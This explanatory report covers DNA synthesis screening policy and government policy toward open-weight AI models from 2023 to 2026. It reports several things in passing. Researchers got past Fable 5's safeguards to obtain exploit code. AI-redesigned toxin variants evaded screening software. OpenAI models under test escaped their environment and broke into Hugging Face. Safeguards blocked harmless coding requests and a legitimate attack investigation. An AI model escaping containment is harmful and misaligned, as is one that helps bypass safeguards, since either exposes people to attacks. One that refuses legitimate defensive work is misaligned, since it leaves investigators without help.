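Kevin Esvelt, the biologist whose team ran the test, told a Senate committee in *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences* (2024) that the FBI had approved it in advance. The person placing the orders used a pseudonym, had no connection to influenza research and falsely claimed to work for an organization that does no laboratory experiments. The suppliers sent enough DNA to make the virus three times over. The team also obtained the genetic material for the poison ricin, according to *MIT researchers ordered and combined parts of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

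Membership of the industry's main consortium made almost no difference. Genetic Literacy Project's *The Spanish flu killed 50 million people* (2024), an opinion piece, reports that 12 of the 13 members tested shipped the fragments, which means that 24 of the 25 other companies did too. The usual claim that the consortium protects 80% of the market is true only if its members catch most dangerous orders, and in this test only one of the 13 did. Members would probably do better against a careless customer, because the team had lightly disguised its orders.

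According to the full account of the test, which *Nature Communications* published in January 2026, several consortium members replied that they had recognized the sequences but shipped them because the fragments were legal to sell. Esvelt agrees that the sales were legal. US rules restrict who may have the complete 1918 virus, but anyone may buy its DNA in pieces. He also says companies don't want to sell harmful DNA to people who shouldn't have it, but no authority tells them which researchers and projects are legitimate.

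The reply explains why companies felt free to ship the DNA, but not why so few first asked what it was for, as the US guidance recommends. According to the Genetic Literacy Project, only one company identified a hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval. Even a supplier with no screening software should have been worried, because an organization without a laboratory was ordering virus DNA to an office address.

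The test did not show that the customer could have made the virus. Esvelt believes that thousands of people have the skills to build viruses from synthetic DNA, though others think the necessary practical knowledge is rarer. The test is also three years old, and some suppliers may have improved since, though a smaller test suggests that others have not. *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, a 2026 strategy from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says that its authors had a short piece of the Ebola genome delivered to a shared office in 2025 with "zero questions". Like the smallpox fragment that The Guardian bought in 2006, the piece is of little use by itself, but the supplier had evidently not checked who was buying it.

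### AI-redesigned proteins

AI protein-design tools can now produce sequences that resemble nothing in a screening database but may function like a natural protein. Biologists use these tools to make better medicines and enzymes, but someone could also use them to redesign a toxin.

In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft published a study of this risk in *Science*. Their partners included two large DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. The team used AI to produce more than 70,000 variants of 72 toxins and other dangerous proteins, then ran the corresponding DNA sequences through four screening programs. The programs flagged nearly all the natural proteins but missed many of the variants, and the worst program flagged fewer than a quarter of them. After software updates, the programs flagged an average of 72% of the variants and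 97% of those that seemed most likely to work.

The second figure matters more, because a redesigned toxin that doesn't work is harmless. But the team used computer predictions to judge which variants were likely to work and did not make any of them, so nobody knows how many of the missed 3% would be dangerous. The programs still missed more than a quarter of the full set, and the predictions could be wrong about some of those.

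The researchers told suppliers about the weakness and helped fix it before publishing, as security researchers do with flaws in widely used software. *Science* also let them withhold the most sensitive data, and IBBIS, a non-profit that works on screening, decides who may see it. This kind of gap is easier to close than the one the MIT test exposed, because a DNA supplier can install an update within days and protect every later order. In the MIT test, better software wouldn't have stopped a company that recognized the influenza sequence and shipped it anyway.

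In November 2026 the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio warned that more capable AI agents may make many current screening protocols inadequate unless the protocols are improved further (Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Monrad and colleagues remain optimistic about screening, but say they would give it lower priority if it proved less robust than they had hoped.

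### SecureDNA and IBBIS

As screening became more expensive relative to the price of DNA, two projects began giving suppliers free software. The MIT Media Lab launched the first, SecureDNA, in 2019. Epstein and colleagues explain that its designers wanted to automate the whole process and produce few false alarms. SecureDNA compares the customer's order with a list of dangerous sequences while both are encrypted, so customers can keep their designs secret and nobody can use the system to read the list.

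The second project began in 2020, when the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the World Economic Forum called for a screening system that suppliers everywhere could share. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) started work in 2024 and offers such a system, the Common Mechanism. It is open source, so suppliers can inspect it, adapt it and run it on their own computers.

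Free software removes the cost of buying or writing a program, which matters most to small suppliers. It reduces the larger cost, the salaries of the experts who review flagged orders, only if it raises fewer false alarms. For example, a company's software might flag 300 of its 10,000 monthly orders, including all 100 that contain pathogen sequences. A program that flagged only those 100 would cut the reviewers' work by two thirds. They would still have to find out who the 100 customers were and what they wanted the DNA for. These checks failed in the MIT test, and no free program can do all of them.

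In 2010 a small company could reasonably say that it had neither screening software nor the staff to write it. Free tools have weakened that excuse. A company that doesn't screen today mostly saves the cost of reviews and avoids losing a few customers.

### Benchtop synthesizers

A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so the customer no longer has to order it from a supplier. It saves researchers the wait for a delivery and keeps their designs private. It also means nobody outside the laboratory sees the sequence unless the manufacturer has arranged for somebody to check it.

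DNA synthesizers move the chokepoint from the companies that sell DNA to those that sell the machines. There are still few enough manufacturers to regulate, but they have less control than a DNA supplier, which can judge each order separately. A manufacturer that checks only the buyer can't see what the machine later produces, who else uses it or who buys it second-hand. To have the same control, the manufacturer has to build machines that won't start a job until screening software has approved the sequence.

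That default is much easier to set before a machine is sold than afterwards, and many synthesizers without such a check are already in laboratories. Sentinel Bio has made securing the machines one of its conditions for success by 2030, but Monrad and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that, as far as they could tell, "not a single person works on this full-time".

### From guidance to a condition on grants

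The US government had not updated its 2010 screening guidance as the technology improved. Officials began a review in 2018, let it lapse and restarted it in August 2020 by asking for public comments. Epstein and colleagues report broad agreement among those who replied that screening should detect dangerous sequences as short as 40 to 50 letters, down from 200, and that the guidance should cover more than the companies selling DNA. In 2023 the government published revised guidance, which was still voluntary.

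That October an executive order on AI told officials to make screening a condition of federal research funding, as an advisory board had recommended in 2006. Under the resulting 2024 framework, researchers using federal life sciences funds could buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines only from companies that followed the framework. Companies qualified mainly by declaring that they complied. The requirement applied from 26 April 2025, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*.

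Nine days later President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety of biological research, giving officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. They took 18 months to do so. Meanwhile, suppliers and universities couldn't be sure which rules the government would enforce, although both the Biden and Trump administrations said they wanted screening.

The White House issued the replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, on 5 November 2026. It takes effect in stages and will apply fully from October 2027. It differs from the 2024 framework mainly in how the government checks suppliers and what a benchtop machine must do. This comparison draws on NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* and CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

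| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy from approved suppliers | Researchers spending federal life sciences funds | Recipients of federal life sciences funds, including those who get them through another institution |
| How a supplier qualifies | Mainly by its own declaration | By using screening software that a federal agency has tested, checking customers and keeping records for eight years |
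| Benchtop machines | Rules on their sale | The machine must also refuse any job that approved software has not cleared, with limited exceptions for offline use |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers asked to report them | Screening services report flagged orders directly, and suppliers report concerns they can't resolve |

NIST, which also ran the competition for the AES encryption standard, will set the standards for software, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and send suppliers its own test orders. The US health department will publish the list of approved suppliers. Regular test orders are probably the most useful change, since the consortium's members had to demonstrate their screening ability only when they joined.

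A researcher who breaches the policy can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years. NTI notes that one researcher's violation can count against a whole university, which gives universities a strong reason to supervise what their staff buy. The policy also links compliance to the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government.

The policy's reach depends on how many of a supplier's customers have federal grants. The J. Craig Venter Institute judged in 2015 that grant holders made up a very large share of American buyers of gene-length DNA, so most big suppliers will probably want approval. A supplier that has paid for a screening system may find it simpler to screen every order. But nothing requires this, and a company that sells only to private laboratories can ignore the policy.

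Biosecurity experts mostly welcomed the policy but pointed out weaknesses. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, gives the views of three. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money for so much work in so little time. Esvelt thought the policy would make misuse harder, but found some of its wording vague and its 50-letter minimum for screening too lax. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines but doesn't require them to. She added that biologists have many ways to alter a microbe without ordering synthetic DNA, and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

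A future president could also withdraw the policy as easily as this one replaced the 2024 framework. Companies have had three sets of federal rules in four years. A supplier deciding whether to hire reviewers or redesign a machine would like some assurance that the requirement will last, and only legislation can give it.

### Bills in Congress and California

Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) on 29 January 2026. According to Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require DNA suppliers to screen both orders and customers, regardless of who funds the research. It would also set up a programme at NIST to test biosecurity tools, and order a review of gaps and overlaps in existing federal powers. A second bipartisan bill, H.R.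 10197, is before the House of Representatives.

Neither bill had become law by mid-November. Both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027, and NTI is already aiming for the next Congress. It wants sponsors to combine the two bills and give the Commerce Department one year to issue binding rules, with a review every two years. It also wants the combined law to cover every supplier, reseller and machine manufacturer selling to American or foreign customers.

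The campaign for a law has unusually wide support. In June 2026 scientists, former White House officials, critics of AI and the heads of major AI companies signed an open letter asking Congress to pass a compulsory screening law that session. Two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, organized the letter. The text, reprinted as GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), acknowledges that the evidence on whether AI already makes biological attacks easier is "genuinely mixed", but argues that the case for screening predates AI and doesn't depend on any particular view of it.

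The letter also asks suppliers to keep records of every order. Records would let investigators trace a dangerous sequence that had passed the first check, and knowing this might deter some people from ordering one. Unlike refusing an order, keeping records can help even when nobody recognizes the danger at the time, but investigators would use them only after something had gone wrong or another warning had reached the police.

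California's Assembly Bill 1864 proposed similar requirements for the state, where many biotechnology companies are based. California's two public university systems may have to meet state rules on buying synthetic DNA as well as the federal ones. Supporters of compulsory screening disagree somewhat about state laws. The open letter encourages states to act, provided they follow existing federal and industry guidelines. Jason Gammack, chief executive of the DNA supplier Ansa Biotechnologies, credits California for acting but thinks a patchwork of state rules would be hard to administer and easy to avoid (Gammack, in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*).

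### Britain and the European Union

Britain published screening guidance for suppliers and their customers in October 2024. Like the American guidance of 2010, it was voluntary. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening a legal duty throughout the EU. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the proposal before it can become law.

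American rules may affect suppliers elsewhere before any treaty does. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign companies will adopt screening to keep their American customers, which could spread the practice further than diplomacy has. The encryption controls had the opposite effect because they restricted what American companies could sell. The November policy instead restricts what American grant holders can buy, so a Chinese or German supplier has to meet the same standard as an American one to get their business.

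### Arguments over compulsion

The commercial case for a law is that it would make every supplier bear the same costs. Gammack calls the present arrangement "largely an honor system", in which a responsible company pays for reviews, delays some orders and turns away some customers, while a company that skips all this may win the business. Now that DNA is so much cheaper, this seems more accurate than Tucker's 2010 view that companies had little reason to cheat. Companies that already screen have an interest in making their rivals pay for it too, and Hopkins lists the risk of regulatory capture by industry among the problems a law must address. A rule that benefits large suppliers can still be good, but regulators should be wary if those suppliers ask for requirements that only they can afford.

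The security argument for a law covering every supplier is that a determined customer could not find a company within its territory that doesn't screen orders. Voluntary codes and grant conditions can't achieve this. Sentinel Bio's more modest targets for 2030 include having more than 80% of suppliers screen orders and 90% of suppliers correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. In the MIT test, about 5% of suppliers declined to ship. Monrad and colleagues also want would-be attackers to remain unsure which companies might let an order through. The government's public list of approved suppliers may undermine that aim, though a company missing from the list may still screen orders.

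The oldest objection to requiring screening by law is that a legal list of dangerous sequences would soon be out of date. Gronvall argued against stricter oversight in 2010 because a database of dangerous sequences would be expensive and too slow to keep up. AI-designed proteins strengthen the objection, since they may match nothing on any list. Congress could keep the list out of the law by requiring suppliers to use software that passes NIST's tests and letting NIST change the tests as often as necessary. NIST could still fall behind, since its duties under the November policy are "subject to the availability of funding". If it were underfunded, every supplier could be left using the same outdated standard, including some that would have done better by themselves.

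A legal requirement to screen would also burden small companies most, because they can't spread reviewers' salaries over many thousands of orders as large suppliers can. Free software would help with part of this problem, and a small supplier could pay an outside service to examine its flagged orders. Hopkins recommends expanding the American industry that provides such services. Some of the burden would also fall on universities. Esvelt expects the November policy to create a great deal of work for their biosafety staff, even though it covers only part of the market.

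Critics also worry that strict rules would send orders abroad. If a law applied to everyone selling into the United States, American buyers couldn't legally avoid screening by ordering from a foreign company. But if it also made American companies screen their exports, as NTI proposes, some foreign customers might switch to foreign suppliers. The loss would probably be much smaller than the one software companies suffered in the 1990s. Foreign buyers rejected American encryption because the rules made the product worse, whereas screening gives a legitimate laboratory the DNA it ordered, sometimes a few days late. The people with the strongest reason to switch are those whom screening is meant to stop, and an American law wouldn't fully stop them until other countries had similar laws.

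## Government policy on open-weight models, 2023 to 2026

A developer can't refuse anyone access to an AI model after publishing its weights, whereas a DNA supplier that makes a mistake with one customer can still refuse the next. A government that wants to keep a model from some people therefore has to act before publication. Until 2026, American and European officials mostly chose not to, because they thought open models added too little danger to justify it. In the summer of 2026, the US government cut off access to two closed models for nearly three weeks, and a Chinese company released an open-weight model almost as good as the best American ones. Officials in Washington and Beijing began to consider restrictions they had previously avoided.

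### LLaMA and the marginal-risk test

In February 2023 Meta offered a family of language models called LLaMA to researchers who applied for access. About a week later somebody posted the weights to the message board 4chan, and hobbyists were soon running them at home. Meta got some websites to take down copies but could not recall the rest. Meta could have kept its later models on its own servers, but it wanted outside developers to build on its work. In July it released the weights of Llama 2 to almost anyone, including most businesses. No American law required Meta to ask permission for the release.

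President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to study open weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published its report in July 2024. NTIA judged open models by their marginal risk, meaning the danger they add beyond that of closed models, search engines and other existing tools. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for future models, so it recommended that officials keep collecting evidence and prepare to act. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes the conclusion that "the government should not restrict the wide availability of model weights". It adds that the US military might benefit from open models, partly by having more suppliers to choose from.

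Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of success with existing tools and a 3% chance with a new open model. The model's marginal risk is one percentage point, and a regulator who blamed it for the whole 3% would overstate its effect. But the marginal risk depends heavily on what the regulator compares the model with. If five models in a row each add one point, and each becomes part of the baseline for the next, each looks nearly harmless even though together they raise the attacker's chances from 2% to 7%. Comparisons with closed models can also mislead, because an open model that is no more capable than a closed one still adds risk if the closed model's developer would have refused the attacker's requests.

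The test also depends on evidence that may come too late. If researchers discover that a published model has made attacks easier, officials can restrict its successors but not the model itself.

In August 2024, California's legislature passed a bill requiring developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic misuse. Developers of open models feared they would be liable for what other people did with modified copies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that a model's size was a poor guide to its danger.

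### The EU's terms for open models

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places fewer requirements on open models. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to write technical documentation for regulators and companies that build on the model. Developers that publish the weights under a free and open licence are exempt, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

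The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their developers must assess risks, test the models against attack and report serious incidents, whether the weights are public or not. European regulators gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*

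Some of the duties are harder to meet for an open model. A company that runs its own model can see how customers use it, but one that has published the weights may learn of an incident only if somebody reports it. The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model, but if the weights have been published, the order would end official downloads without affecting the copies people already have.

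### The US rule of January 2025 and DeepSeek-R1

A week before Biden left office in January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It mainly governed exports of advanced chips but also required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The rule exempted published weights, much as the Bureau's predecessor had exempted published encryption code in 2000. Officials judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being.

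A second exemption applied to any closed model less powerful than the best open one. Developers of open models could therefore free closed models from control by improving their own. The rule also restricted weights that foreign companies trained on American-controlled chips, unless the companies published them. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* pointed out that this gave companies that wanted to escape American control a reason to publish.

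The controls on weights never took effect. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said would have stifled innovation. More than a year later, the Bureau was not enforcing the rule but had not published a replacement, according to Malay Mail (2026).

By then the best open models were coming from China. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, free for anyone to use commercially. R1 worked through problems step by step and came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model on many tests. The United States could make it harder for DeepSeek to get chips, but no American rule on weights could have stopped a Chinese company from publishing its models' weights.

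American officials had worried that open models from the United States would help China. After DeepSeek released R1, they also worried that the rest of the world would build on Chinese models. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American developers to publish weights but left the decision to them. It also directed CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to evaluate Chinese models. The administration had already promised lighter regulation and would probably have left open weights alone without R1, but R1 gave it a national-security reason to promote them.

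### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing. Amazon researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government then learned of their report.

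On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person use either model. Under US export law, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country can count as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, as its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that day. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

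Export officials often tell a company by private letter that certain sales need a licence. They have regularly used such letters to control chip sales to particular Chinese customers, but a letter covering every foreigner was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identified two other novelties. The Commerce Department had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The letter also departed from three opinions the department issued between 2009 and 2014, under which using software over the internet without receiving the code was not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought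 the department didn't already have it.

Anthropic objected that the bypass was too minor to justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. It tested other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported that many could find the same flaws and all could write the same exploit code. This is a marginal-risk argument, since an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have got the same help elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result. The argument also applies only to what Amazon's researchers found, and officials may have feared that other people would find a more serious bypass. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

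On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick allowed selected organizations to use Mythos 5 again. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners the government had approved, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI had limited the release at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal".

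The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models and report malicious activity. He added that the department could reimpose the controls (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic had also trained an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests. It blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests than the previous classifier did.

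The government gained more influence over future releases without writing a general rule. Anthropic promised to give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for judging how serious a bypass of safeguards is. One of the scale's four criteria is how much more the bypass lets a user do than existing tools would, so companies may soon apply a version of the marginal-risk test to closed models too. A customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the order, arguing partly that the department had exceeded its powers. Now that the order is gone, the courts may never decide whether access to a hosted model is an export.

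The shutdown also gave foreign competitors a selling point. On 13 June the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2, promising access that no border could interrupt. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe this as a response to the order, though Z.ai must have trained the model well before. Some European lawmakers called the US government's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and said the EU needed its own AI. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open-weight models' share of use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, rose from under 2% in late 2024 to about 61% among the top models in 2026. Most of that growth probably came before the order, and OpenRouter's figures are a poor guide to the whole market because many customers of closed models buy directly from the developer.

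Anthropic could obey the order within hours because customers used both models on computers that it or its cloud partners controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights, the same order could have stopped further downloads from the company, but people could have kept using the copies they already had.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July and published its weights later that month. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, K3 scored near the top of industry tests at a much lower price than its rivals. One index ranked it third in the world, though Moonshot admitted that it "still trails the most powerful proprietary models" (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*).

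On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported signs that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models. In 2025 the Commerce Department had discussed a narrower measure, adding several Chinese AI companies to its Entity List. Americans need a licence to supply goods, software or technology to companies on that list. On 23 July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of secretly training on the outputs of American models, a form of distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table". But Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that the administration still supported open-weight models in general. Its public complaint was about how Moonshot had built K3, which a ban on open weights would not obviously have addressed.

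Technology companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It compared open weights to open-source software, which runs much of the internet and many of the US military's systems. Nvidia makes most of the chips that run AI models, so it gains when more companies can run their own. But open weights can be useful whatever Nvidia's motives, and Uren gives an example from that month. OpenAI models that were being tested without safeguards escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours. Uren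 also warns that someone could remove the safeguards from a future open model and use it to carry out such an attack.

Some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. A source quoted by Axios had said that leading AI companies or their allies lobbied for one every few months. In a statement Anthropic published in late July, Dario Amodei replied that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He described models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. His main fear was that an authoritarian state would build the most powerful AI, which it could do without publishing any weights. His second fear was that people would misuse AI in cyber or biological attacks. Open weights could make that more likely, he wrote, but banning American businesses from using them would not help, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

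Amodei wanted tighter limits on chips and distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He rejected the industry letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that a capable model might help someone produce a pandemic virus quickly, while developing a defence would take years even in the best case.

Several critics of a ban on open models also favoured compulsory precautions. An article in Tech Policy Press agreed with the industry campaign that a ban was "a terrible idea" but said open models should still be subject to duties to reduce risk. *Regulate, Don't Ban* suggested that the US could make access to its market depend on passing tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposed several tiers of release instead of a choice between open and closed. Others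 wanted more direct restrictions. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* called for tests, standards and limits on Chinese models, which it said lacked guardrails.

These proposals are closer to a ban than they first appear, because a government has to decide what happens to a model that fails its tests. The US government can forbid an American developer to publish such a model, but if a Chinese developer publishes one, the government can only restrict its use in the United States, which Amodei thinks won't stop attackers. He acknowledges that testing would have to be global and include China. Without China, testing would still cover American models and give defenders warning about foreign ones, but it could not stop a dangerous foreign model from becoming available.

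Opponents of any restriction on Chinese models argued on economic grounds. An article from Brookings, a Washington think tank, compared a ban to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars. It said the tariffs had raised prices and argued that American companies should innovate faster. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argued that the government should make safer American open models a national priority. This could steer businesses towards better-protected models without forbidding anything, if the American models were good and cheap enough to compete.

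The administration settled one part of the dispute in August, when it completed a framework for the voluntary reviews it had set up in June. Under these reviews, developers can give officials early access to their most capable models. The framework states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Whether to limit the use of Chinese models was a separate "access and procurement fight", still under negotiation. In November, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers were still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* (2026) what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it. As of early December, the administration does not appear to have announced a ban.

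### What a ban could reach

Few people could run Kimi K3 at home. It has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 1.4 terabytes even when each is compressed to four bits. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes at least ten. Most users therefore rely on a company to run it for them. This makes hosting companies a chokepoint for the largest open models, though not for the many that fit on a laptop.

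In 2025 the administration considered an order that would have let cloud companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any resulting breach. Large companies might have checked the models more carefully or charged customers for the risk, but smaller ones would probably have stopped hosting them. The order could have steered American businesses towards other models without making it illegal to possess the weights.

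Other measures would affect different groups:

| Possible measure | Who would have to comply | Who could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on government use | Federal agencies and perhaps their contractors | Other businesses and individuals |
| Entity List | Anyone supplying American technology to the developer | People who only download its weights |
| Liability for hosts | Cloud companies under US law | People with their own hardware or a foreign host |
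| Ban on business use | Companies that fear fines and audits | Individuals, criminals and foreign users |
| Removal from repositories | Hugging Face and other American sites | People with copies or access to foreign sites |

An Entity Listing could still discourage American companies from paying Moonshot or working with it, even if using downloaded weights remained lawful. A ban on business use would reach further, because companies have lawyers, insurers and customers who ask what software they use. But these people might not always find out, since the coding company Cursor built Composer 2 on an earlier Kimi model and outsiders had to work this out for themselves. Officials would also have to decide how much an American company must change a Chinese model before it counts as a new one.

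The US ban on Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, shows what such a rule can do to ordinary software. In 2024 the Commerce Department barred Kaspersky from selling its products in the United States or sending updates to American customers. People could keep using the copies they already had without penalty, but antivirus software soon loses its value without updates. A downloaded model, by contrast, keeps working as before. It may fall behind newer models, but that won't matter to someone who wants it for a task it can already do.

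Removing weights from Hugging Face would inconvenience many people whose tools fetch models from there automatically, but determined users could still find copies on foreign websites or file-sharing networks. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* judged an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce for this reason. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. For a model that is already public, those are mostly the businesses that host it or build it into products. A ban could therefore sharply reduce ordinary American use of K3 while leaving the people most likely to misuse it with a working copy.

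### Weights as speech

An American ban might also violate the First Amendment. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein persuaded two courts that encryption source code was speech, but his case ended without a final appeals ruling. The same argument is harder to make for weights. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, but nobody writes a model's weights, and no person can learn what the model does by reading billions of numbers. A court might conclude that weights are more functional than expressive.

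Defenders of open weights can answer that publishing even technical information is usually protected, and that researchers study weights to find out how models work. They can also cite *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive political publications from abroad. On this view, a person in Ohio has a right to download a model from Moonshot, even though Moonshot, as a Chinese company operating abroad, may have no First Amendment rights of its own.

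The result would probably depend on the kind of restriction. A rule requiring a licence to publish weights resembles the encryption rule that Bernstein challenged, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints. A rule on what cloud companies may sell, or a decision about which software the government buys, looks more like ordinary business regulation. Even if weights are speech, a court could allow restrictions aimed at what a model does, as the appeals court did with the DVD program DeCSS.

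Bans imposed by the president alone face another obstacle, because the main law on emergency economic sanctions does not let the president block the import of "informational materials". In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exception to halt restrictions on the Chinese video app TikTok. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's owner to sell the app or leave the American market, mainly because of the data TikTok collected on Americans. A ban on Chinese weights would therefore be more likely to survive a court challenge if Congress authorized it. But data collection would be a weaker justification for that ban, since a model running on an American company's computers need not send anything to China.

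### China's balance of openness and control

The Chinese government has more control over the supply of new open models than the US government does, because most of the strongest ones come from Chinese companies. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) says that the Chinese government could certainly stop these companies from publishing weights. So far it has mostly encouraged them. Chinese companies have few advanced chips, so they struggle to serve customers worldwide while training new models. Publishing the weights lets customers run the models on their own hardware, and it also attracts users abroad who might distrust a service run from China.

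In July 2026 President Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to "encourage open source and openness". Some observers took this as a commitment to open weights, but Webster points out that the phrase dates from a 2017 plan, before modern language models, and that Xi also called for "security and controllability". Nine days before the speech, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options included barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank.

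Webster doubts the common prediction that the Chinese Communist Party will turn against open models because dissidents could use them. Anyone trying to reach many people in China has to use platforms that check users' identities and monitor their posts, and the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a likelier reason for a crackdown. Beijing has a reason to hold off on a ban until it sees a serious risk, because China's own companies would lose foreign users. An American ban, by contrast, could protect American AI companies from competition.

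By August 2026, Chinese policy was moving towards three tiers, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). Companies would be free to release models with basic capabilities, would need a security review for frontier models, and would have to keep the most sensitive ones within China.

On 16 October the Chinese government published draft export controls that would add 23 AI technologies to its lists of prohibited and restricted exports. The prohibited ones include core technology from large models trained on key sensitive national data, and from AI agents that serve defence or core government functions, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. Exporting the restricted technologies would require a licence.

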